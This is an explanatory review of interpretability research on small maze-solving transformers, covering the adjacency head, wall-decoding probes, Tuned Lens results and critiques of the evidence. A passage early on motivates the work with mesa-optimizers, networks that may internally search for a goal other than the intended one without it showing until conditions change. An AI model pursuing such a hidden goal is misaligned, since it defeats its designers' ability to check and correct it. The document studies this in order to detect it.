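# Adjacency heads in maze-solving transformers: the finding by Michael Ivanitskiy's team and the evidence for it

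## Mazes written as text, and the head the team expected to find

An adjacency head is a component of a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, that has been trained to solve mazes. The network receives each maze as a string of symbols. The head puts most of its weight on the cells one open step away from the cell the path has reached, and little on the cells behind a wall. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues reported and named the head in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023). Their work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a trained network computes by examining its insides. Researchers in that field often pick small models and simple tasks because they have little hope of working out everything a large model computes.

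The project came out of AI Safety Camp, a research programme on reducing risks from AI. One team member's note, *Maze Solving Transformer Models*, dates the cohort to March to June 2023. Michael Ivanitskiy, then a second-year doctoral student in applied mathematics, led the team, and his proposal, *Understanding Search in Transformers*, explains how he came to use mazes. At the AI safety company Conjecture, he had tried to find search inside a fairly large transformer trained on human chess games. That proved too ambitious, partly because it was unclear what "finding search" would mean. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, a post the team published under their forum names (tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues, 2023), later gave a working definition in which a model searches if it considers possible future steps while deciding on the next one. Mazes seem to require this, and they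 have known solutions and are very easy to generate.

Ivanitskiy also argued that if two ways out of the starting cell both look plausible and a model reliably takes the right one, it must in some sense have solved the whole maze before writing its first step. The argument depends heavily on the model being reliable, since rules of thumb can also pick the right exit fairly often. The team conceded that it might be hard to tell a sophisticated search from a collection of crude heuristics.

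Ivanitskiy was interested in search because of safety. A network that searches internally, which the literature calls a mesa-optimizer, may be searching for something other than what its designers intended, and the difference may stay hidden until conditions change. When the forum user TurnTrout complained that the team's first wording of this left unclear who desired what, a team member gave an example: if the target was always in the top right corner during training, the model might learn to head for that corner wherever the target is. If researchers could locate the search inside the network and identify what the network is searching for, they could check that goal or replace it. Ivanitskiy did not think this best case was particularly likely. He added that it would be very good news if transformers turned out to be incapable of search, because that would give researchers more time.

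### A maze as the model receives it

*A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes the software that generates the mazes and turns them into text. A made-up three-by-three maze illustrates the scheme. Coordinates give the row first, then the column, both counted from zero. S is the start and E is the end.

```
#######
#  S  #
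##### #
#E#   #
# ### #
#     #
#######
```

The model gets this instead:

```
adjacency list   (1,2) <--> (0,2) ; (2,1) <--> (2,0) ;
                 (0,0) <--> (0,1) ; (1,1) <--> (1,2) ;
                 (2,2) <--> (1,2) ; (0,2) <--> (0,1) ;
                 (1,0) <--> (2,0) ; (2,1) <--> (2,2) ;
origin           (0,1)
target           (1,0)
path             (0,1) (0,2) (1,2) (2,2) (2,1) (2,0) (1,0)
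```

The real format differs from the listing only in using special markers, instead of labels, to open and close each of the four parts. The adjacency list names every pair of cells with an opening between them. Each entry takes four tokens (the units a transformer processes): a cell, a two-way arrow, a second cell and a semicolon, which is the separator token. The software shuffles the entries. *maze-dataset* (Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues, 2025) shows one five-by-five maze twice, with the entries in different orders and some of the pairs reversed. A six-by-six maze with no loops and no sealed-off cells has 35 entries, so 140 tokens of connections come before the origin.

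The text does not list the walls. A three-by-three grid has twelve pairs of adjacent cells, the list above has eight entries, and the four missing pairs are the walls. To confirm that there is a wall between (0,1) and (1,1), one has to check the entire list and find no entry that pairs them.

The text also contains no geometry. The model receives "(0,1)" as a single token rather than as two numbers. That token is an arbitrary item in its vocabulary, and nothing about it marks it as closer to (0,2) than to (2,2). The model also receives each token's position in the text, but the list is shuffled, so an entry's position gives no information about where its cells lie on the grid. The model has to learn the geometry in training, which is possible because, over millions of mazes, only side-by-side cells ever share an entry. The team's May post puts the number of pairwise relations between tokens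 at n⁴ for an n-by-n grid, or 1,296 for a six-by-six grid. Separate tokens for row and column would cut that number drastically. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, nevertheless kept one token per cell for a later set of models, mainly because it makes a model easier to analyse with standard tools. Since the project ended, *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) has used a version of the adjacency-list format to test large language models.

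The model trains on whole sequences, including the solution, and learns to predict each next token. At test time it gets the text up to the point where the path should begin and generates the path one token at a time, always choosing the highest-scoring token. The software doesn't stop it from outputting a cell behind a wall or on the far side of the grid, so any ability to make legal moves has to come from training.

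### Two kinds of neighbour

Two cells are lattice neighbours if they are side by side on the grid, whether or not a wall separates them. Lattice neighbours with no wall between them are connected neighbours. In the small maze, (0,1) has three lattice neighbours, (0,0), (0,2) and (1,1), but is connected only to the first two. The path to (1,1) takes three steps, through (0,2) and (1,2). Detours can be much longer. In the maze printed in the 2025 library paper, a wall separates the origin (1,3) from the target (2,3) next to it, and the shortest path between them has 15 steps.

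The numbers 3 and 15 are both odd because every route between lattice neighbours takes an odd number of steps. Each step through the maze changes either the row number or the column number by one, so the sum of the two switches between even and odd. Lattice neighbours always have one even sum and one odd sum, so a route between them must switch an odd number of times. If a wall blocks the direct one-step route, the shortest possible route takes three steps. This holds even if the maze has loops.

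This affects how to read any plot of attention against distance through the maze. A head that ignored walls would put weight on cells one step away and on some cells three, five or seven steps away (the lattice neighbours behind walls), but not on cells two or four steps away. Weight on a cell three steps away doesn't establish that a head ignores walls, though, because the cell may be three steps down a corridor rather than just behind a wall.

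The two relations also differ in where a model can get them. The cells (0,1) and (1,1) are lattice neighbours in every maze, so training can store that fact in the network's weights. Whether there is an opening between them varies from maze to maze, so the model can get that only from the list in the prompt.

### What an attention head does

For each token position, a transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers. It starts as the learned embedding of the token, and each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as the channel through which the layers communicate. Attention heads are the parts that carry information from one position to another. A position can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens.

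What a head adds at position i comes to

h = M (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aᵢxᵢ)

where the x's are the residual-stream vectors at the positions so far. The a's are the attention weights, which are never negative and sum to one. To get them, the head computes a "query" from the current vector and a "key" from each vector in reach, and a good match between the two yields a large weight. M is a matrix that training fixes, and it determines what the head extracts from those vectors and in what form it writes the result. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separable operations: the a's say where the head reads, M says what it writes.

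A picture of a head's attention is therefore an incomplete description of the head, because it shows the a's but not M. Also, by the fifth layer the vector at the token (0,2) no longer represents (0,2) alone, since earlier heads may have added information about other tokens.

The best-known head with an identified job is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A comes up again, the head predicts B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines such heads by two properties, prefix matching (finding where the current token occurred before) and copying (raising the score of what came next). In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain why this takes two layers. The vector at B initially contains no information about A, so the second A can't be matched to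 it until a head in the first layer copies A's identity there. A head in the second layer, working from the second A, can then look for a token whose vector contains A's identity, find B, and copy it.

### What the team predicted in May 2023

The post of 7 May 2023 appeared before the team had published any results and invited readers to make their own guesses. Its prediction about neighbours had two parts.

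The first was that a trained model might contain "lattice-adjacency heads". At the token for a cell (x,y), such a head would attend to the tokens for the surrounding cells, whether or not there are walls between them. One layer is enough for this, because the query for (2,3) only has to match the keys of the same four tokens in every maze.

The second part concerned walls. The team expected a circuit, meaning several components that together carry out one computation. It would find where the current cell occurs in the adjacency list, then look for the cell on the other side of the arrow. They thought this would need at least two attention layers, "similar to induction heads".

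The comparison is a good one, but the maze list is harder than the textbook case. An induction head attends to the token that came after an earlier copy of the current one, whereas in a shuffled list of pairs the current cell's partner is equally likely to come before or after it. If the partner comes after, the standard mechanism works with a slightly longer reach. A first-layer head copies the identity of the pair's first cell to the position of the second, and a later head uses that information to find the partner. This fails if the partner comes first, because information moves only forwards and the partner's position cannot contain anything about a later cell. The 2022 induction-heads paper describes a mechanism in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that avoids this problem. One head finds earlier copies of the current token and retrieves their position, and a second attends at a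 fixed offset from there. Alternatively, a token that comes after both cells, such as the semicolon, can collect information about the two of them. Each of these methods also takes two layers, so the team's minimum holds whichever one a model learns. The team did not commit to a mechanism in the post.

The prediction deserves some credit because it specified which tokens would get the attention weight and how many layers the job would take, and it could have been wrong on both counts. But it was one of several guesses, including that the model would detect bottlenecks, discard dead ends and explore several paths in parallel, and some of them were likely to be right. It also wasn't made blind, since Ivanitskiy's camp proposal already mentions some "very rudimentary" looks at attention, and the post refers to models jumping over walls.

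The "adjacency head" that the team reported in December mostly respects walls, unlike the similarly named "lattice-adjacency head" from May, which ignores them. The post had attributed respect for walls only to the two-layer circuit.

### The two models

By December the team had trained many transformers with different settings and focused on two, nicknamed hallway and jirpy. Both follow the design of the GPT language models but are far smaller.

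| | hallway | jirpy |
|---|---|---|
| Training mazes | without forks | with forks, varying sizes |
| Number of training mazes | 3 million | 5 million |
| Layers | 6 | 12 |
| Attention heads per layer | 4 | 16 |
| Width of the residual stream | 128 | 256 |
| Parameters | about 1.2 million | about 9.6 million |
| Tokens that training scored | the whole sequence | the path only |

In a maze without forks, no cell has more than two openings. A path that starts in the middle of a corridor requires one decision, which way to set off, and after that each cell has a single way on. Hallway's task is therefore path-following, whereas jirpy has to choose at every fork. On unseen six-by-six mazes, jirpy produced exactly the right path in 82.4% of those with forks but no loops. Hallway did so in 38.3% of forkless mazes, and only 54.3% of its paths there never crossed a wall.

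The team found the adjacency head in hallway. The paper's other main result, that simple classifiers can read the walls of the maze off one internal vector, comes from jirpy. Hallway has 1.24 million parameters and jirpy has 9.64 million, according to both the paper's main text and the team's poster, *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, by Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues. The table of settings in the paper's appendix swaps the two figures, which makes hallway look almost eight times too large. The depths and widths in the same table also show the mistake, because a standard GPT layer has roughly twelve times the square of its width in weights. That comes to 1.18 million for hallway's six layers of width 128 and 9.44 million for jirpy's twelve layers of width 256.

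## The head in the path-following model that attends to connected cells

Testing whether hallway can solve whole mazes is too broad to show which of its 24 attention heads matter, so Ivanitskiy and colleagues split maze-solving into tasks that each require a single token. In each task, the model receives the correct text up to some point, and the team checks whether its highest-scoring next token is the right one. The table gives hallway's scores on unseen six-by-six mazes. Each score is based on 256 samples.

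| Token to predict | Mazes without forks | Mazes with forks |
|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the path | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Origin | 91.0% | 100.0% |
| First step away from the origin | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| Random cell in mid-path | 97.3% | 92.2% |
| Target | 95.7% | 93.4% |
| Marker that closes the path | 86.7% | 100.0% |

The team studied the adjacency head on the mid-path task, which in a maze without forks requires only following the corridor. The only real decision is the first step, and 71.5% accuracy there is a weak result because a coin flip would be right at least half the time.

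Hallway's 97.3% accuracy on mid-path steps is compatible with its getting only 38.3% of whole paths exactly right. If errors were independent, it would get ten mid-path steps in a row right 76% of the time. Multiplying by its scores for the origin, the first step, the target and the closing marker lowers this to about 41%.

### Which heads favour the right cell

To find the heads behind these predictions, the team used direct logit attribution. A logit is the score a model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The residual stream is a running sum, so apart from a rescaling step each final score is a sum too, and one can work out how much of it a given head contributed directly. The team's measure for a head is

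C = average over samples of LayerNorm(R) · (E(c) − r(c))

where R is the head's output at the last position of the prompt, LayerNorm is the rescaling, c is the correct next token and E(c) is the vector against which the model scores c. The reference r(c) is the average of E(t) over every token t other than c. C is therefore the amount the head adds to the score of the correct token, minus the average amount it adds to the rest of the vocabulary.

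The team says in a footnote that, as far as they know, this choice of reference is not common practice. It is more common to subtract the score of a particular wrong answer, as Xu (2026) does in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*. With the team's reference, a head that ignores walls can score almost as high as a perfect one, as an invented example shows. Suppose the vocabulary has 54 tokens and the current cell has four lattice neighbours, two of them connected. A head that ignores walls adds 2 to the scores of all four neighbours and nothing to any other token. The correct cell gains 2, and the other 53 tokens gain 6 between them, or 0.11 on average, so C is 1.89. A perfect head adds 2 to the correct cell alone, so its C is 2.00.

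| Tokens to which the invented head adds 2 | Correct cell against the average of all others | Against a neighbour behind a wall | Against the cell the path just left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct cell | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both connected neighbours | 1.96 | 2.00 | 0 |
| All four lattice neighbours | 1.89 | 0 | 0 |

The team's measure barely separates the three heads, so a high value shows that a head favours the correct part of the grid but gives almost no evidence about walls. Either of the other two comparisons would have been more informative.

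Direct attribution also leaves out part of a head's influence. *Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) separates a head's direct effect on the scores from its indirect effect through later components that use its output. Leaving out the indirect effect is less of a problem for the adjacency head than for heads in earlier layers, because it is in layer 5, hallway's last layer (the team numbers layers from 0). The only component after it is that layer's MLP, a small network that processes each position separately, which could still amplify or cancel the head's output.

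The team ran the attribution on unseen mazes without forks and found three heads, including the adjacency head (layer 5, head 3). Layer 5, head 0 attends to recent occurrences of the current cell's own token, mostly between the markers that enclose the target. A match there means the path has reached the target, so this head may help the model stop at the right point, although the team does not propose that. The head does not contribute when the model has to output the origin, which makes sense because the current token is then a marker, not a cell.

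Layer 1, head 2 attends to the marker that closes the target section. The team guesses that it is part of something like an induction head working in reverse, in which a later head attends to the token just before that marker to retrieve the target. They did not identify the later head.

### Where layer 5, head 3 attends

The attribution can hardly detect walls, so the claim that this head respects them depends on its attention. The team shaded the cells of five random unseen mazes by the weight the head gave them on the mid-path task. They then took a sample of 200 and made two plots of weight against distance from the current cell. In the first, they measured distance across the grid, ignoring walls. In the second, they counted steps through the maze, and the weight falls "overwhelmingly" on cells one step away.

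Some of the head's attention goes to cells at longer odd distances, which the team attributes to lattice neighbours behind walls. If so, the head attends mostly, but not only, to connected cells.

The leak may come from hallway's token embeddings. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found that, for cells close together on the grid, the distance between two embeddings correlates with the distance between the cells. An embedding is the same in every maze, so it can reflect the grid but not the walls of a particular maze. Training also scored hallway's predictions within the adjacency list, which directly rewarded learning the grid. If some of the similarity between nearby cells' embeddings survives to layer 5, the query from the current cell will partly match the keys of all its lattice neighbours, and the head will give a little weight to neighbours behind walls. This is a conjecture, because the team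 contrasts the head with the embeddings but does not trace the leak to them.

The weight at odd distances may have another explanation. In later maze models, Spies and colleagues found first-layer heads that specialise in cells with an even coordinate sum or in those with an odd one. If hallway divides cells similarly, the head might slightly favour every cell of the opposite kind, including distant ones, which would also put weight at odd distances. Comparing walled-off lattice neighbours with other cells the same number of steps away would distinguish the two explanations.

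### What mazes without forks can show

How much "overwhelmingly" means depends on the mazes. A maze without forks is a single corridor, and cells off the corridor have no openings. They have no entry in the adjacency list either, so the text never mentions them, and a head cannot attend to a cell that is not in the text. Assume that the 200 samples came from such mazes, as those for the attribution did. Then even a head that ignored walls would put most of its weight one step away, simply because many of the wrong cells are missing. Here is a small invented corridor:

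```
(0,0) --- (0,1) --- (0,2)
                      |
(1,0) --- (1,1) --- (1,2)
```

A head that ignored walls and spread its weight evenly over the lattice neighbours that occur in the text would put 72% of its weight on connected cells, averaged over all six cells. At (0,1), it would put two thirds on connected cells and one third on (1,1), which is behind a wall and three steps away. At (0,2), it would put all its weight on connected cells, because the cell to the right is not in the text. The real head probably does better than 72%, given the team's wording, but they report neither a percentage nor a baseline of this kind.

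The head could find the connected cells by looking up which cells are paired with the current one in the adjacency list, as in the two-layer circuit that the team predicted in May 2023. Earlier heads could have recorded which cells appear together by layer 5. The adjacency head would then only need to match the current cell to the entries that contain it, without using a map of the maze.

One could test whether the head does a lookup by comparing its attention to different copies of the same cell's token. In the corridor above, (0,2) occurs in two entries, once with (0,1) and once with (1,2). When the path is at (0,1), a head doing a lookup should attend more to the copy of (0,2) that shares an entry with (0,1), while a head that responds only to which cell a token names should attend to both equally. The published plots show attention by cell, not by position in the text, so they cannot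 distinguish these cases.

Some of the weight at distance one could also come simply from attention to the previous token. The cell the path has just left is always one step from the current cell, and its token comes immediately before the current one, so a head that only looked back one token would have all its weight at distance one. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because a head that copied the previous cell would favour the wrong answer, and attribution would then have been a poor way to find it.

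A lookup would still respect walls, so none of this refutes the team's description, but it does make the achievement more modest. "Respecting the maze's topology" would only require retrieving the cells connected to a given cell, of which there are at most two, and if the head gives weight to both, some other component has to rule out going back. These mazes also don't show how the head would behave at a junction. Hallway scored 92.2% on the mid-path task in mazes with forks, which suggests that its path-following carries over quite well, but many of those steps are also along corridors, and the score measures the whole model rather than one head.

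### The missing ablation

The team did not remove the head to see whether the model got worse, which would be the most direct check of the head's importance. They called their attribution "correlational" and wrote that future work would include ablations and other interventions to establish a causal link between the heads and path-following. The poster by Ivanitskiy and colleagues also lists finding out whether the structures play a causal role as a next step.

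The gap is serious because heads with the right attention pattern may not matter. Xu tested three language models with about a billion active parameters on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". In one of them, Pythia 1B, some late heads attended strongly to the correct name, but removing the five most selective of these heads raised accuracy by seven percentage points. Xu interprets this to mean that earlier layers had already encoded the answer and the late heads were reading it off. A head in hallway's last layer could also be reading off an answer that earlier layers had encoded.

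In the same experiments, Xu also removed those five heads together with a second group of late heads. Accuracy fell from 90.4% to 37.6%, further than after removing the second group alone. Heads can compensate for one another, so if hallway performed well without its adjacency head, that would not prove that the intact model doesn't use it.

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, describes a method that would suit hallway well. It ranks heads by how varied their outputs are, screens them for an attention pattern that fits the task, then removes the candidates and compares the damage with that from removing randomly chosen heads in the same layers. Xu considers each step unsound on its own. The adjacency head has undergone something like the screening step, with attribution in place of the ranking.

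In a 51-million-parameter model that Xu trained to retrieve a code word, removing four candidate heads cut accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four others from the same layer left it unchanged. Hallway's layer 5 has only three other heads, so one could remove each of them as a control. Xu also trained that model six times from different random starting points, and each run solved the task with different heads. The maze team studied only one training run of hallway, so it is unknown whether a second run would also produce an adjacency head.

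Ablating the head would need some care. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found that a natural way of coding an ablation deletes part of the attention layer's output after the heads' contributions have been mixed, so it does not remove a single head. In GPT-2 small, none of the five heads that looked most important under this method were among the five that a correct ablation identified. Accuracy can also miss a head's effect when a model is nearly always right, because removing the head could reduce the model's confidence without changing its top answer. GPT-2 small scored 99.5% on Huang's copying task, and Hallway scored 97.3% on the mid-path task. The probability of the correct cell would be a better measure, and the probability of cells behind walls would test the specific claim.

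Even a clean ablation would not prove what the head does. In *Ablation-Reversible Heads Don't Transfer*, Quirke (2026) examined heads in three language models of seven to eight billion parameters. The heads were necessary for a behaviour, encoded it in a form a linear classifier could read, and restored it when put back. Yet patching their activations into a different prompt routinely failed to transfer the computation.

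In a footnote to his camp proposal, *Understanding Search in Transformers*, Ivanitskiy called explicitly rebuilding a circuit the standard way to test whether one understands it. Rebuilding this one would require specifying which earlier heads prepare the adjacency list, what the adjacency head's query matches, what the head writes once it has found a neighbour, and what stops the path from turning back. The 2023 results show only where the head attends and, roughly, the direction of its output.

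The team's plots also cover only one task. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that researchers at the AI company Anthropic use to examine attention heads across ordinary text. It reports that a head's behaviour there "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests". One head, which earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line, also attends between the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and between the pieces of long words. Hallway is a much easier case because it was trained only on mazes. But most of its text is the adjacency list, which it was also trained to predict, and the plots show the head only in mid-path. The head could well have a second function in the list.

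### How later work describes the finding

The team's wording varies in strength. Their main paper describes the heads as "implicated in finding valid subsequent tokens", which fits the evidence, but it also says the head learns to respect the maze's topology. The workshop version, *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2024), is the most careful, reporting "preliminary evidence" for adjacency heads that "may play a role" in computing valid paths.

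*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (April 2026) says, without that caution, that maze-trained transformers have been shown to have specialised adjacency heads that respect maze topology, and credits the result to Nolte and colleagues. This is almost certainly a citation error. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, by Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024), compares ways of training a model to solve mazes, and itself cites Ivanitskiy's team for showing that one can decode a maze from a model's internal state. The 2026 paper lists both works in its references, cites the Ivanitskiy paper in its appendix for a different purpose, and summarises the supposed Nolte result in wording close to Ivanitskiy's conclusion.

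The summary also attributes both adjacency heads and a decodable representation of the maze to the same transformers, but the team found the head in the hallway model, which has no clear linear representation of the maze.

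## The maze decoded from a second model, and how that bears on the head

Ivanitskiy and colleagues decoded most of a maze's walls from a single vector inside jirpy, the larger model, which trained on mazes with forks. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal vectors while the network stays unchanged. If a probe can predict a fact about the maze, the vector contains information about that fact that a weighted sum can extract.

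### One probe for each possible wall

All the probes read the vector at the marker that opens the path. This marker is the last token of the prompt at test time, so the vector there can include information from the whole adjacency list, the origin and the target. The team trained a separate probe for each layer, cell and direction. A six-by-six grid needs 144 probes per layer, or 1,728 for jirpy's twelve layers.

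Each probe p is a list of 256 numbers, as long as the vector it reads. It predicts a wall next to cell (x,y) in direction d if

R · p(x,y,d) > 0.5

where R is the residual-stream vector at the opening marker in the layer in question. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Every interior wall has two probes, since the wall to the right of one cell is also the wall to the left of the next, and nothing forces the two to agree.

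The average accuracy of jirpy's probes over 15,000 mazes was highest at layer 2 and fell in later layers. The team also probed other models from its training runs. Among those that solved mazes accurately and had a decodable maze (above 90%), probe accuracy peaked at layer 2 in four out of five and at layer 3 in the rest. In models that solved mazes poorly, probe accuracy often peaked later and never exceeded 80%.

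### What 90% accuracy means

Belinkov (2021) asks in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, whether a probe score of 87.8 is high or low and what to compare it with. The maze paper gives no overall baseline, though it notes that the probes for outer walls can score perfectly by always predicting a wall.

The baseline is 65%, the score of someone who had never seen the maze and guessed "wall" at the border and "open" everywhere else. A fully connected six-by-six maze without loops has 35 openings, and each counts twice, once from each side. Of the 144 slots, 70 are therefore open, 24 are on the outer border and always have a wall, and the other 50 are interior walls. The guesses would be right for the open slots and the border slots, 94 in total.

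This figure depends heavily on the type of maze, and the paper does not specify which type the 15,000 were. Jirpy's own training mazes varied in size and were dense only within six-by-six blocks. Here is the same calculation for three kinds of maze:

| Test mazes | Guess made without seeing the maze | Slots right |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected 6×6 maze without loops | Wall at the border, open inside | 94 of 144 (65%) |
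| The same maze, always in one corner of a 7×7 grid | Open inside the block, wall elsewhere | 146 of 196 (74%) |
| A single corridor of 12 cells in a 6×6 grid | Wall everywhere | 122 of 144 (85%) |

If the test mazes were of the first type, an accuracy above 90% is clearly a real result, and even the weak models' 80% would be well above guessing. The abstract's claim that one can "faithfully reconstruct the entire maze" is slightly overstated, because at 90% accuracy about 14 of the 144 slots would be wrong, and one missing wall can change the shortest path.

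Belinkov also describes a stricter comparison, which is to train the same probes on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, but its vectors still depend on the input, which probes can exploit. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) made this comparison for a transformer trained on the board game Othello, using small neural networks as probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), the error rate was 26.2% on a random network and 1.7% on a trained one, so the probes classified almost three quarters of the squares correctly even without training the network on Othello.

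A random maze network would probably beat the guessing baseline too. Suppose one of its heads spreads its attention evenly over the adjacency list. A cell occurs in the list once for each of its openings, so the head's output would reflect how many openings every cell has. Those counts can reveal a lot. In the three-by-three example maze, they determine every wall:

- The corners (0,2), (2,0) and (2,2) have two openings each, so both of their inner sides are open.
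- (1,2) has three openings and only three lattice neighbours, so it connects to all of them, including (1,1).
- (1,0) and (1,1) have one opening each, and the steps above have already used both.
- The corner (0,0) has one opening, and since it can't lead to (1,0), it must lead to (0,1).

A linear probe can't chain deductions like this, and the counts leave more of the maze undetermined in larger mazes, but the probe could still use the counts to improve its guesses. Jirpy's vector probably contains more than counts. One layer of attention is enough for counting, yet the probes did best at layer 2. The weak models could also have counted, but they stalled at 80%. Training a probe on the counts alone would show how much of jirpy's accuracy they can explain.

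### Whether jirpy uses the map

Even if the map is there, jirpy may not use it. Belinkov calls the disconnect between the probe and the original model a main limitation of probing. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a one-layer Othello model contained a linear representation of the board but did not use it to choose moves, whereas a four-layer model did use one.

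This is a plausible concern for jirpy because its map is located at the opening marker. There, the model only has to predict the origin, which it can copy from the prompt without using any information about walls. Wall information stored at the marker can help only if later positions in the path read it. One could test this by preventing the path's cells from attending to the marker and checking whether jirpy starts producing paths that cross walls.

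Another test is to change the vector itself, as Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) did in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* with an eight-layer transformer trained to solve Sudoku. Their probes detected whether a digit already occurs in a given row, column or box. When they altered the vector along those probes' directions to represent the digit as already there, the model's top prediction changed in 99% of cases. Nobody has a result like that for jirpy, and Spies and colleagues write that the earlier maze work could not isolate any causal features.

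The maze team had indirect evidence from training. They trained new probes on versions of jirpy and hallway saved at different points in training. In jirpy, the probes' accuracy rose fastest when the model's performance did. The team connected this to grokking, a sudden improvement in how well a network handles new examples, which earlier research had linked to structured representations. They called the evidence "suggestive but incomplete", which is fair because learning to read the adjacency list properly would improve both the solutions and the probes, even if jirpy never used the vector at the opening marker.

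The comparison across models is weaker evidence still. Some models solved mazes well without a linear map of the maze that the team could decode, so good performance doesn't seem to require one, although the very best models had it. Of the models' settings, only the width of the residual stream and the length of training seemed to correlate with performance, both weakly. A wider residual stream also gives each probe more numbers to work with, so width might explain part of the link between solving mazes well and having a decodable map.

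### What the Tuned Lens adds

The team also used a second method, the Tuned Lens, on jirpy. It shows what a network would predict if it had to stop at an earlier layer. A transformer normally converts only its final vector into scores for the next token. Applying that step to an earlier vector often gives poor results, because different layers may represent the same thing differently. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues therefore train a "translator" for each layer in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). The translator multiplies the layer's vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Training adjusts both to bring the resulting prediction as close as possible to the network's final one.

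The translator learns from the network's own output, whereas the wall probes learn from the true maze. As Belrose and colleagues point out, its training therefore does not reward it for learning anything beyond what the network has learned. But it reveals only information relevant to the next token.

At the cells along the path in 50 of jirpy's solutions, the maze team measured, layer by layer, how much probability went to all lattice neighbours of the current cell and how much went to connected neighbours. (The figure's general caption places the measurement at the opening marker, but the detailed caption and the main text place it at the cells, which makes more sense because a marker has no neighbours.) After the first layer, the vectors already contained significant information about whether the next token would be a cell. Connected neighbours became relatively more probable after layer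 2.

Only the last of these results, the shift towards connected neighbours, requires information about the particular maze, so it is a better sign that jirpy has read the adjacency list. The network can store the other two facts in its weights, because a cell in the path is always followed by another cell or by the closing marker, and lattice neighbours are the same in every maze. The timing of the shift fits with cells in the path reading the map at the opening marker, since layer 3 is the first that could use what layer 2 wrote there, but it fits equally well with those cells reading the adjacency list directly.

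### A head in one model and a map in another

| | Adjacency head | Decoded maze |
|---|---|---|
| Model | hallway | jirpy |
| Training mazes | without forks | with forks |
| Layer | 5, the last of six | clearest at 2, out of twelve |
| Position | a cell in mid-path | the marker that opens the path |
| Evidence | attention weights and direct logit attribution | linear probes |

In discussing the Tuned Lens, the paper connects the two findings by suggesting that jirpy's later layers enforce the validity of the next token more strongly, "perhaps owing to the effects of the heads" identified by attribution. But the attribution was done on a different model, hallway. The conclusion goes further and announces future work on how "these elementary heads operate over the linear world model", although the paper has not shown that one network contains both.

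The suggestion is plausible, since the two models share a design and a text format, and jirpy also has to find connected cells at every step. Hallway's head is in its last layer, where one would look for a late refinement. But the paper reports no attribution for any of jirpy's 192 attention heads, and jirpy's MLPs could do the refining instead. The team could have checked by repeating the attribution and attention plots on jirpy's later layers.

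On the published evidence, we can't infer anything about the decoded map from the adjacency head. The head appears in hallway, where the team found no clear linear map, so a network evidently doesn't need one to develop such a head. A lookup in the adjacency list would be enough. We also can't infer an adjacency head from a decoded map, because jirpy could have a map and use it without any head like hallway's.

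Hallway may still represent the maze in some form. The poster by Ivanitskiy and colleagues comes close to denying this, stating that training to follow paths "doesn't lead to World Models", but the paper says only that hallway does not learn a clear linear representation. Braun (2026) writes in *Excess Separability* that a failed linear probe is weak evidence of absence, because it shows only that one cannot linearly decode the property at the chosen point.

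The probes may have targeted the wrong facts. Kniazev and Fijalkow's probes for the digit in each Sudoku cell reached only 80% accuracy, while those for the digits present in each row, column and box were perfect. They also note that linear probes on the Othello model worked only after researchers tested for whether a piece belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. Hallway might likewise represent a corridor as a sequence of cells, each linked to the next, without directly recording walls.

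The poster's explanation is also hard to confirm because the models differ in other ways. Jirpy is almost eight times as large, its vectors are twice as wide, and it was scored only on the path during training, whereas hallway was scored on the whole text. Any of these differences could affect whether a map forms at the opening marker. Training a model of jirpy's design on mazes without forks would isolate the effect of the task. The probes would then need to be compared with a higher baseline, because answering "wall" everywhere can score 85% on corridors.

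Finally, the probes covered only the opening marker. A path-follower needs just the connections of its current cell, and it can fetch those from the list when it gets there, so it would gain little by gathering the whole maze at that marker. The information could instead stay spread over the list, with each connection recorded next to its own entry. Spies and colleagues later found this arrangement at the separator tokens in two other maze models.

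## The first-layer heads that record connections in the later models

After the 2023 work, Spies and colleagues looked for representations of the maze inside two stronger models, nicknamed Stan and Terry. This time they also altered those representations to see whether the models' paths changed. They posted the study in December 2024 and revised it in March 2025. They presented it at a workshop on world models at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, according to the conference programme. Four of the study's eight authors had worked on the 2023 paper.

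Both models were trained on mazes without loops, either fully connected five-by-five ones or sparsely connected six-by-six ones, placed in a seven-by-seven grid. The team trained models with two ways of representing a token's position in the text and chose the best model of each kind. Stan adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. Terry uses rotary positions, which means its heads rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so how well two tokens match depends on how far apart they are.

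| | Stan | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | learned | rotary |
| Layers | 6 | 6 |
| Attention heads per layer | 8 | 4 |
| Width of the residual stream | 512 | 512 |
| Parameters | 19.2 million | 19.0 million |
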